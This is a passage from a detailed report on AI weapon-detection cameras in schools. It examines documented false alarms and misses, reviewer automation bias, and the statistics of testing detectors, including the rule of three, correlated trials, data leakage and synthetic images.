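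The multi-task system's developers attribute the weapon detector's high precision to the 2,071 unlabelled phones, banknotes, wallets and cards in their images. They give no results for a version trained without these objects, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A site's own false alarms are probably the best source of hard negatives, because they show which objects the detector mistakes for threats on those cameras. A developer could add every image that reviewers reject to the next round of training. Reviewers' mistakes would then matter more, since a real gun rejected as a phone would train the detector to ignore similar guns.

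Training also can't separate objects that look the same in the images. If a pistol and a phone both appear as a dark rectangle 16 pixels wide, training the detector to score the phone lower will lower the pistol's score too. Replicas are even harder, because using realistic toy guns as hard negatives would train the detector to ignore real guns. Alerts about replicas are therefore hard to avoid.

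### Confirmation over several frames

Requiring a detection in several frames before raising an alarm adds delay but removes brief mistakes, such as when a reflection looks like a gun barrel for a fraction of a second.

The multi-task study measured the benefit for fire and smoke but not for weapons. The test used 24 video clips showing fire or smoke and 25 harmless clips. The detector alone raised an alarm for all 24 fire or smoke clips and 13 of the harmless ones. With confirmation and several other filters, the system raised an alarm for 23 of the 24 and only one of the 25. This large improvement may not carry over to weapons, because a fire usually stays in view, while an attacker may put a gun away after a second.

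The other filters worked much less well without confirmation. On single images, filters for confidence, size and colour reduced the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but they also cut the share of fires and smoke detected from 89.7% to 53.6%. The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, r / f in Bayes' rule, rose only from 4.6 to 6.0. The system therefore lost more than a third of its correct detections, while each alarm became only modestly stronger evidence of fire or smoke.

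Checking for a detection across several frames does little to catch a mistake that persists. In the same study, combining frames raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33, but most of the remaining plates were misread in nearly every frame. Similarly, a broom that looks like a rifle from one camera angle will pass a five-frame test.

### Checking detections with a second model

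A second-stage model, such as the large one that Eagle Eye Networks runs in the cloud, checks flagged images before a person does. It can look at more of the scene, which may show that a suspected rifle belongs to a marching band.

Suppose the second model keeps 95% of real guns and lets through 5% of the first model's mistakes. In the illustration, false detections would fall from 821 to 41 a day, and recall would fall from 90% to about 86%. This is a very good trade, but it assumes that the second model can easily reject the first one's mistakes. Those mistakes are the images that look most like guns, so if the second model let through half of them, about 410 a day would remain.

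A vision-language model could act as this second check. The system could give the model the flagged image and ask what the person is holding, so it could name objects the detector has no class for. Little evidence has been published on this approach, and the Indian study of iron rods and sticks gives no accuracy figure for its vision-language check.

The main danger is that the second model rejects a real gun and no person looks at the image. A supplier could reduce this risk by keeping every image and using the model's answer only to decide which ones reviewers see first. If there are too many images to review, people could check a random sample of the rejected ones, but guns are so rare that a small sample would probably contain none. Staged tests with replica guns would reveal more about how often the model wrongly rejects a gun.

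### The case for flagging anything doubtful

Suppliers argue that a gun-detection system should flag doubtful cases. Omnilert maintains that its software worked as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo defended his company's alert about a Florida student who had held a clarinet like a rifle and told The Washington Post that it was better to dispatch police than not to. He said superintendents and police chiefs want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt".

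The argument for a low threshold is strong when alerts go only to a reviewer. At four seconds per image, reviewing all 821 false detections in the illustration would take 55 minutes a day. Someone has to be available whenever the cameras are running, so monitoring costs more than 55 minutes of labor a day. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring. But if review is quick and reliable, a low threshold finds more guns with little harm to students.

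It is weaker when the alert goes to the police, because a false alarm can bring armed officers to a child. Alaimo's defence covers this second decision as well as the first. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned in the same article that false reports could lead to dangerous encounters and alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously.

Alarm fatigue can also cancel the benefit of a low threshold. Suppose a sensitive system detects 95% of guns, but staff are so used to false alarms that they respond promptly to only 70% of its alerts. They would then respond promptly to about 67% of guns. If a less sensitive system detected 85% of guns and staff responded promptly to 95% of its alerts, they would respond promptly to about 81% of guns.

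Outsiders cannot tell which of these ZeroEyes' service resembles. Jacobs reports that the company has released little data on its accuracy or false alarms, and the Florida district gave no figures for how many of its alerts were real threats.

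## What do recorded failures show about the people and procedures around the model?

In the best-documented failures of gun-detection systems, much of what went wrong happened outside the model. At one school, the gunman's pistol never came into view of a camera running detection. At another, staff cancelled a false alarm within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway.

These cases are not a representative sample. False alarms that bring the police make the news, but when a reviewer wrongly dismisses an alert about a real gun, the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone fires the gun.

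### Antioch High School, January 2025

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired 10 shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed one student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but did not detect the pistol.

Accounts of why the system missed the gun differ slightly. Omnilert's chief executive told NBC News that the gun was not visible, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. A company spokesman told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but the gunman did not show the weapon to any that were running gun detection. A spokesman for the Nashville district said after the shooting that the images were not "close enough to get an accurate read", according to *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon*. Omnilert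 has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where feasible.

These accounts could all be true of different cameras, but they need different remedies. If a nearby camera was not running detection, the school could have switched it on. If the gun was too far away, the school needed a closer camera or a narrower view. A camera that covers a cafeteria 20 metres wide with 1,920 pixels shows a 20-centimetre pistol as about 19 pixels long, well below the minimum of 45 or 50 that suppliers recommend. While the gun was in a pocket or bag, no camera could have detected it.

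Even perfect detection at the first shot would have achieved little in the cafeteria, because if the alert had taken five seconds, only 12 seconds of shooting would have remained. To prevent the attack, the system would have had to detect the gun before the student reached the cafeteria, and he had come from a nearby restroom.

Antonyous Henin, who was grazed in the arm by a bullet, has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the system. His complaint contrasts the failure with marketing claims such as "unparalleled reliability" and alleges that Omnilert failed to warn schools about known limitations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* suggests that the failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because Omnilert could be liable for not disclosing limits on camera placement, lighting and distance even if its software worked as designed.

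The district said in its defence that the system works, but not in every spot. The same could reasonably be said of any camera. It is less clear whether anyone had told the school which spots the system did not cover.

### Kenwood High School, October 2025

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, two groups of people checked the software's mistake. The first accepted it and the second rejected it, but this did not stop the police response.

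On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. This timeline combines the district's account with details from the complaint that the four students later filed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in Allen's hand, and Omnilert's staff approve the alert |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out to school and police staff |
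| 7:05–7:06 | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Several officers drew their guns. They handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon.

Omnilert's spokesman said that the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

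The three officials who cancelled the alert agreed with Allen, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. They were the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police sergeant. Omnilert had sent the district a short video and the camera's location along with the image, and the extra context may have made the object easier to recognise.

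### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system's effectiveness and possible bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators found that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text message with the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

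This can explain how she missed the message, but the small screen was not the only design problem. Staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before she reported it, and nothing on the image she was looking at seems to have shown the cancellation. The investigators recommended that everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that all recipients see alerts in the same format.

The investigators also found only weak evidence of training. School staff said that administrators had attended in-person sessions before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's police officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with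 central security staff. This suggests that the district's head office was still unsure of the procedure two or three days later, which may help explain the principal's mistake on the evening of the incident.

The inspector general recommended training school executives and the police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

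The investigators concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. They said it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes racial bias played a part. He doubts the technology works properly on dark-skinned people, and he questions whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students.

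The reason given for the finding does not settle either point. A model that does not use race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if it is less accurate at distinguishing a dark phone from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. Testing this would require filming people with different skin tones carrying the same harmless objects in the same places and comparing the false alarms. Davis's question about the principal concerns a human decision, so testing the software could not answer it.

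### The lawsuit of November 2026

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students. The students allege unlawful searches and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on the allegations.

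The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). The district has said that she did not know about it.

A second dispute concerns the police. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) says the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. The complaint also alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not examine it before drawing their guns.

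The message may also have become more alarming as people passed it on. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a UA.News summary of reporting by Ars Technica, reports that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The district's timeline describes the call as a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" by the time the first officer arrived. If both accounts are right, the principal's doubt was lost between the principal's message and the officer's arrival.

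In October 2025, after the incident, Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. In November 2026, it apologised to the students and said that what happened to them should not have happened. It still defends flagging anything doubtful, but now stresses that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

The district declined to comment to WMAR-2 News on the filing. In *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), however, its spokeswoman told TMZ that all its schools use Omnilert as one part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety.

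### How a cancelled alert can stay cancelled

Baltimore County sends alerts to some people who have to act on them and to others who only need to know. Including the second group creates more opportunities for mistakes. If the district received 5,000 alerts over two years and sent each to 15 people, it would send 75,000 notifications. If people wrongly acted on one in 75,000, the district could expect about one incident like Kenwood in that time. With five recipients per alert, it could expect about one every six years.

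One solution is to notify principals only after central staff have validated an alert, but this could delay steps such as locking the doors. The review at Kenwood took between one and two minutes, and some shootings are over by then. A compromise would be to tell principals at once, label the alert as unconfirmed, and let them take only steps that are easy to reverse.

The cancellation should also appear wherever someone can open the original alert, because a second text message is easy to miss. The software could replace the image with a cancellation notice. Screenshots can keep circulating after the alert has changed, so a police dispatcher could check its current status by its number before sending officers.

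Those checks matter most before the police take over. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control over the alert once officers are involved.

A strict rule against questioning cancellations can also cause harm. If the three officials had mistaken a real gun for a bag of chips, such a rule would have stopped a worried principal from getting help. Baltimore County Public Schools now tells administrators with concerns to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. This gives them a way to object if someone is available to take the call, including at 7 p.m.

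### Parkville High School, 2025

Another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*, students moved to a supervised area while officers searched the school, and normal activities resumed after the police found no weapon. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) also reports that officers found no threat.

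The database's summary doesn't identify the object or the person who validated the alert, so it is impossible to say which part of the process failed. The response may even have been sensible, if nobody could rule out a threat from the picture. Moving students to a supervised area is also much less dangerous than confronting one of them at gunpoint.

### Lawton Chiles Middle School, December 2025

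ZeroEyes' model mistakenly flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's human reviewers didn't catch the mistake and passed the alert on. The school went into a "code red" lockdown, and police responded.

The review worked as intended by ZeroEyes' standard, which is that any doubt is worth a police response, but it failed any school that pays for human review to prevent this kind of lockdown.

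Jacobs reports that the principal told parents there had been no threat, but also asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". Students will still hold instruments, umbrellas and sports equipment in odd ways. A reviewer who could phone the school's front office before calling the police might have learned within a minute that the object was a clarinet, but if it were a rifle, a minute would be a long delay in calling the police.

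### Guns that the systems are said to have found

Failures are only part of the record. Districts and suppliers also report that these systems have found real weapons, but the supporting evidence varies.

*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) credits an AI system in one district with identifying six real firearms. That count is more informative than ZeroEyes' total of more than 1,000 guns, which includes fakes. Police records for the six cases could show whether the system found each gun before a person did.

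Baltimore County Councilman Julian Jones said in a joint statement that school and police officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert provided information that "helped prevent bad outcomes". Jones had publicly demanded a review of the system, so he had little reason to overstate its benefits. But the statement gives no dates, objects or outcomes. Officials in Seminole County, where Lawton Chiles is located, were just as vague when they called ZeroEyes an effective deterrent.

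An arrest is stronger evidence. Undark describes one from January 2025, when a search found a loaded gun in a student's backpack. However, an Evolv entrance scanner detected the gun, and a camera could not have seen inside the bag.

A system can also detect a gun without preventing a shooting. Undark cites a 2024 paper in *Security Journal* that emphasises how little evidence there is that AI systems have prevented shootings in places such as schools. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification" and that the money could have paid for a counsellor. His comments challenge the assumption that late warnings are the main problem, although an earlier alert could still help.

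### Why reviewers miss rare targets

At Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, reviewers accepted harmless objects as guns. Research on visual search suggests that they could also make the opposite mistake.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on cluttered backgrounds. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

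A later series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), helps to explain this. People seem to apply something like a confidence threshold of their own, and they raise it when targets are rare. This reduces their false alarms but makes them miss more real targets, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes.

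Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

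Omnilert's first reviewers probably see guns even more rarely. In Baltimore County, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects requires the police. Reviewers see replicas and other convincing lookalikes more often, which may keep them somewhat more alert.

### Why reviewers accept a machine's suggestion

People also tend to trust a machine's answer, which pushes them towards accepting false alarms. Psychologists call this automation bias.

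In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that pointed out events they needed to respond to. When the computer failed to mention an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When the computer recommended something that their reliable instruments contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

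Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied trained experts in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of these ratings wrong on purpose. This is how often the radiologists chose the correct rating:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
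|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. ZeroEyes' use of military and law enforcement veterans may therefore reduce automation bias without removing it.

### How closely do these experiments resemble reviewing a gun alert?

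The laboratory volunteers had to search a whole picture, whereas a gun reviewer usually sees an enlarged object that the software has already found. The reviewer is therefore unlikely to overlook the object and only has to decide what it is. The higher personal threshold that comes with rare targets could still affect this decision, but the 30% figure should not be applied directly to gun reviewers.

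The mammogram studies are closer in some ways, since trained people judged real images. But a radiologist can take much longer than the three to five seconds ZeroEyes advertises for its process. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a student in a flight simulator harms nobody, while a gun reviewer knows that dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths. The reviewer therefore has a strong reason to forward doubtful images, especially if the employer encourages it.

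The two effects therefore counteract each other, and their balance may vary between companies, shifts and reviewers. Only testing the reviewers themselves would show which effect is stronger.

Airport security tests its screeners by sometimes inserting a picture of a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and recording whether the screener notices. A gun-detection company could similarly mix staged images of guns, phones and clarinets into its reviewers' queue, then remove them before any alert goes out. A school might learn, for example, that reviewers dismissed 10 of 100 staged guns and accepted 20 of 100 harmless lookalikes, which would be much more informative than an advertised review time.

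The staged images would also let reviewers see guns more often. In the 2007 experiments, short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again.

### What would a test of the model have caught?

The table compares what a test on labelled images could have shown with what else each school needed to check.

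| School | What that test could have shown | What else the school needed to test |
|---|---|---|
| Antioch | How small a gun the model can detect, but not which areas the cameras cover | Someone carrying a replica through the cafeteria and the routes to it |
| Kenwood | That objects held like a gun can trigger false alarms | A drill in which staff cancel an alert and check whether anyone still acts on it |
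| Parkville | Unknown, because the object is unidentified | A record of who validated the alert and why |
| Lawton Chiles | That a clarinet can look like a rifle, if the test included instruments | Staged images sent to the human reviewers |

A more accurate model might have prevented the false alarms at Kenwood and Lawton Chiles. But Omnilert and ZeroEyes both choose to flag doubtful objects, so the schools would have needed to prepare for mistakes even if the model had tested well. The Kenwood drill would have required very little. Someone could have told the police in advance, sent a test alert one evening, cancelled it two minutes later, and phoned all 15 recipients to ask whether they thought there was still a gunman at the school.

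## How much testing would show that a detector is reliable?

To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of guns, a tester needs about 300 independent staged trials without a miss, more than most schools could arrange. False alarms are much easier to measure, because a building's cameras already produce the footage.

### The rule of three

In a staged trial, someone carries a replica gun past a camera and the tester notes whether an alert follows. If the detector misses a share p of guns, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the value of p at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

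(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A detector that missed at least 1% of guns would pass that test at most 5% of the time.

Small tests show much less about a detector's reliability than people tend to assume. If a school stages ten walks with a gun and the system detects it every time, the system could still miss one gun in four.

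One miss does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. These are the numbers of independent trials needed for 95% confidence:

| Misses in the test | To show under 10% | To show under 5% | To show under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting, because adding trials after each miss until the total looks good enough will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time. If the supplier corrects the model after a miss, the next test needs new recordings, since the old ones have been used for training.

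A good detector can easily fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of guns, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), which sets the rules for certifying devices such as fingerprint and face readers, applies its limits to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, not to the measured error rate. Suppliers are expected to aim well below the limit so that their devices don't fail by chance.

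Measuring a miss rate takes more trials than showing that it is below a given limit. *Biometric Testing Best Practices, Version 2.01*, a guide to testing the same kinds of device, gives a "rule of 30", which says that a tester needs to observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. That means about 300 trials for a detector that misses one gun in ten, and about 3,000 for one that misses one in a hundred.

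### Why 300 clips can count for 19

These figures assume independent trials. A tester short of volunteers might film ten actors 30 times each, but those 300 clips would not be independent. If the detector misses a short actor in a dark coat once, it will probably miss that actor again, so the actor's other 29 clips add little information.

The within-actor correlation, ρ, measures how alike one actor's results are. It is 0 if one clip says nothing about the same actor's other clips, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for groups of m results, called the design effect:

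design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

With 30 clips per actor and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 29 = 15.5. Dividing 300 clips by 15.5 leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent trials. The table applies the same correction to other plans and shows the ceiling on the miss rate if the detector misses nothing:

| Actors | Clips per actor | Total clips | Equivalent independent trials | Miss rate below |
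|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 19 | 14% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |

At this correlation, ten actors can never count for more than 20 independent trials, however often the tester films them. The biometric guide likewise recommends recruiting as many people as is practical before collecting more attempts from each.

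The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it is high compared with values in educational research, most of which lie between 0 and 0.2. At 0.1, the 300 clips would count as about 77 trials. The tester cannot estimate the correlation from the results of a test with no misses, because every result is the same. The tester could instead estimate it from the detector's confidence scores, which still vary between clips, or assume a cautious value.

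Reusing actors is only one way to make test trials similar. If 300 different people carry the same black replica past the same camera on the same afternoon, testers learn a lot about how the detector handles different people but very little about how it handles different cameras, guns or lighting.

### False alarms are cheap to measure

Almost every detection in a school's ordinary footage is a false alarm, so someone only has to check the images the detector flagged, not label the millions in which it found nothing.

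To show that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm a day across 9,500 cameras, Baltimore County would need 28,500 camera-days (three times 9,500) without a false alarm, by the rule of three. The whole network records that much in three days.

If the detector does raise false alarms, testers can measure their rate quickly from the footage. At the 41 a day in the earlier illustration, one week would produce 287. That is more than the 260 errors the biometric guide requires for 90% confidence that the measured rate is within 10% of the true rate, provided the errors are independent.

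But three days share the same season and timetable, and will probably not include a school play, a snowfall or a baseball practice. Since the footage costs so little, it makes sense to run the test for a whole term or longer.

Evidence about misses is harder to collect, because each trial needs a person, a replica gun, a building that is empty or whose occupants have been warned, and advance notice to the police. The trials are also artificial, because volunteers tend to hold the gun where the camera can see it. According to the guide, bored volunteers may start to experiment or become careless, and after many walks in a day they probably move differently from an attacker.

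### A weapon detector tested on 2,191 images

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports a weapon test on 2,191 images, 444 of which contained no weapon, but gives no separate error count for those 444.

If the detector made no mistakes on the 444 images, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 3/444, or about 0.7% per image. At that rate, a camera that examined one image a second could still produce a false detection about every two and a half minutes. The true rate may be far lower, but 444 images are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million independent images, again with no mistakes.

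The test also measured a different system from the one in use, which applies a stricter confidence threshold of 0.7 and waits until it has detected a weapon in several frames. The developers report no precision or recall for that system. They did run it on a clip in which a weapon appears, and it raised the alarm after 3.2 seconds, but one success is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

The paper's conclusion gives the share of missed weapons as about 7%, but the measured recall of 90.2% implies nearly 10%. The fire detector raised one false alarm in 25 harmless clips, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%.

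The FIDO Alliance's scheme requires the supplier to fix the threshold before the test and use it for both kinds of error, which avoids the mismatch of settings. A buyer of a gun detector could ask for the same, with the frame rule and any second model switched on during the test.

### Leaks between training and test images

Many developers split their images at random, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing. This works badly for video, because 96% of test frames then have a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. A frame's two neighbours are both in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

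*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured how leakage affects scores by deliberately moving images between the training and test sets of a clean split of road scenes. Each of the first two steps raised mAP by more than 12%. Adding more leaks to a split that already had some never raised the scores by more than 5%. This suggests that a developer could check a suspicious dataset by leaking some images on purpose. If the score hardly changes, the split was probably leaking already.

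Collections of separate photographs also have overlap between their training and evaluation images, but less of it. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap in all five datasets it checked for this, including COCO, where it affected about 1.4% of the test images, which is too few to change most scores much.

The weapon detector above was trained and tested on the existing splits of two public datasets. Its developers describe the test images as unseen, which may be true of each file, but they don't report checking the training set for near-copies.

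Keeping all the frames of a video in either the training set or the test set removes the worst leaks between the two. A gun detector needs a stricter rule, because two videos from one corridor share the walls, the camera and often the actors. The developer should reserve whole buildings, replica guns and the people carrying them for the test set, and test on footage recorded later than any in the training set.

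Splitting by building also shows how small many tests are. If a detector performs well in all of three unseen buildings, it could still perform badly in up to 63% of other buildings, the upper limit at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). With 30 buildings, that limit falls to about 10%.

### One condition at a time

An overall miss rate can hide poor performance in one condition, as Maven's overall figure for tanks did with snow. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug side effects, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group. The ceiling for each subgroup then depends on the number of trials in that subgroup. If 270 of 300 successful walks took place in daylight and 30 at dusk, the ceiling on the miss rate is about 1% in daylight and 10% at dusk.

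Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four levels of light, three distances and two kinds of gun make 24 combinations, and showing a miss rate under 1% in each would take about 7,200 walks. Showing a miss rate under 10% would take 29 walks per combination, or 696 in total.

A tester who can do only 60 walks could do them all in the hardest conditions in which the supplier promises the detector will work, with the smaller gun at the greatest distance in the dimmest light. A detector that succeeds there will probably succeed in easier conditions, but this is an assumption, and some problems, such as glare from a glass door, occur only in bright light.

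### Silent trials on live cameras

In a silent trial, the complete system runs on a site's own cameras, but its alerts go only to the people running the test, not to principals or police. A false alarm therefore takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

The biometric guide distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test uses stored images, a scenario test uses volunteers in a realistic setting, and an operational test uses the real site and its real users, over whom the tester has little control. A silent trial is closest to an operational test. It includes conditions that a set of test images leaves out, such as badly aimed cameras, compressed video and drama club members carrying swords.

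The rule of three again determines how long the trial must run. To show that false alarms occur less than once in a given period, the trial has to run for three such periods without a false alarm. A single school could show a rate of less than one a month in three months, but showing less than one a year would take three years, so schools would do better to pool their results. The pooled rate is an average for the group, and a school with a troublesome camera may have many more false alarms than that.

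A silent trial provides almost no evidence about how often the detector misses guns, because a real gun will probably never appear during the trial. To measure misses, the tester can add staged walks without telling the reviewers which days they fall on. The tester can also use these walks to measure the time from the gun's appearance to the reviewer's decision. Testing what happens after that, such as whether a principal notices a cancelled alert, requires a separate drill.

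Before the trial starts, the supplier should agree not to change the model or threshold while it runs, because any change would restart the trial period. There must also be someone in place who can call the police at once if a reviewer sees what looks like a real gun, even though the trial is otherwise silent.

### Can synthetic images replace staged tests?

Simulation could produce thousands of staged attacks in any lighting, but it is hard to know whether a detector would score similarly on real attacks.

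Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, rebuilt a Dutch road junction in the Unity game engine. They tested two sizes of YOLOv8 on 60 real and 1,000 simulated frames for each of four conditions. The table gives average precision out of 100, at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25:

| Condition | Small model, real | Small model, simulated | Large model, real | Large model, simulated |
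|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 67 | 55 | 79 | 73 |
| Day, rain | 65 | 54 | 79 | 72 |
| Night | 64 | 36 | 76 | 56 |
| Night, rain | 53 | 38 | 61 | 59 |

The simulation correctly showed that the large model is better and that rain hardly matters by day, but its night results were misleading. On real images, darkness alone lowered the small model's score by 3 points, and rain at night lowered it by another 11. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 19 points, and rain did not lower it further. An engineer relying on the simulated scores would have worked on the lighting and ignored the rain.

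Some of the difference may come from the small real sample, which had only 60 similar frames from one 15-minute video. The team also found that part of the difference came from trucks, which were more common in the simulation.

A simulated test can be good enough to choose between models even when its scores are wrong. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that find debris on roads in drone images, using 76 real images and 200 that an image generator made by editing real drone frames. All four models had lower F1 scores on the synthetic images, but they ranked in the same order. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.74 on real images and 0.67 on synthetic ones, and came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set. The order of the other three was less certain.

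False alarm rates differed much more between synthetic and real images. One model, Rex-Omni, made 1.9 false detections per real image and 10.2 per synthetic image, although it found about as much debris in both. A prediction based on the synthetic images would have overestimated the number of false alarms a reviewer would have to check by a factor of about five.

In the team's second comparison, the top-scoring model also changed between real and synthetic images. Faster R-CNN came first of four detectors on real drone images of traffic, with a score of 20.5, but last on synthetic ones, with 26.4. RF-DETR rose from 19.1 on the real images to 39.1 on the synthetic ones, where it came first. The real scores were close together, and the two sets showed different kinds of scene, so the generator may not be the only cause. But the synthetic images clearly lacked small objects. In the water-rescue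 scenes, only 0.35% of synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real ones, the size group that includes a distant drone or pistol.

Test scores are most misleading when the training and test images come from the same generator. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), an image classifier trained on pictures from the generator Flux-dev labelled 95.5% of new Flux-dev pictures correctly but only 19.3% of real photographs. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a detector trained on synthetic images, from 98.5% recall on synthetic test images to 75.5% on real ones. A supplier that trains a detector on rendered guns should therefore never quote its score on rendered guns as evidence of reliability.

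The biometric guide rejects artificial images altogether, partly because they favour systems that model images in the same way as the generator. That rule is probably too strict when the aim is to find weaknesses. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that a simulation can change one factor, such as fog, and keep everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible with real footage. If the detector fails in simulated fog, the tester has good reason to stage a few real walks in fog. The tester learns less from a success, because the simulated fog may not be realistic enough.

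Simulated trials can also make an estimate from a small number of real trials more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this for self-driving cars by pairing each real event with a simulated copy, then running many more simulations. The difference between the extra simulations and the paired ones shows whether the real sample was unusually easy or hard, and the method corrects the real average accordingly. For one measure, the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions, 138 real events gave the same precision as 807 would have without the simulator.

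That saving depended on a correlation of 0.995 between the real and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulations would replace only about a quarter of the real trials. Rare misses are also harder to handle than distances, because if the detector misses nothing in the real walks, there are no real misses to compare with the simulated ones.

### What a safety case can cover

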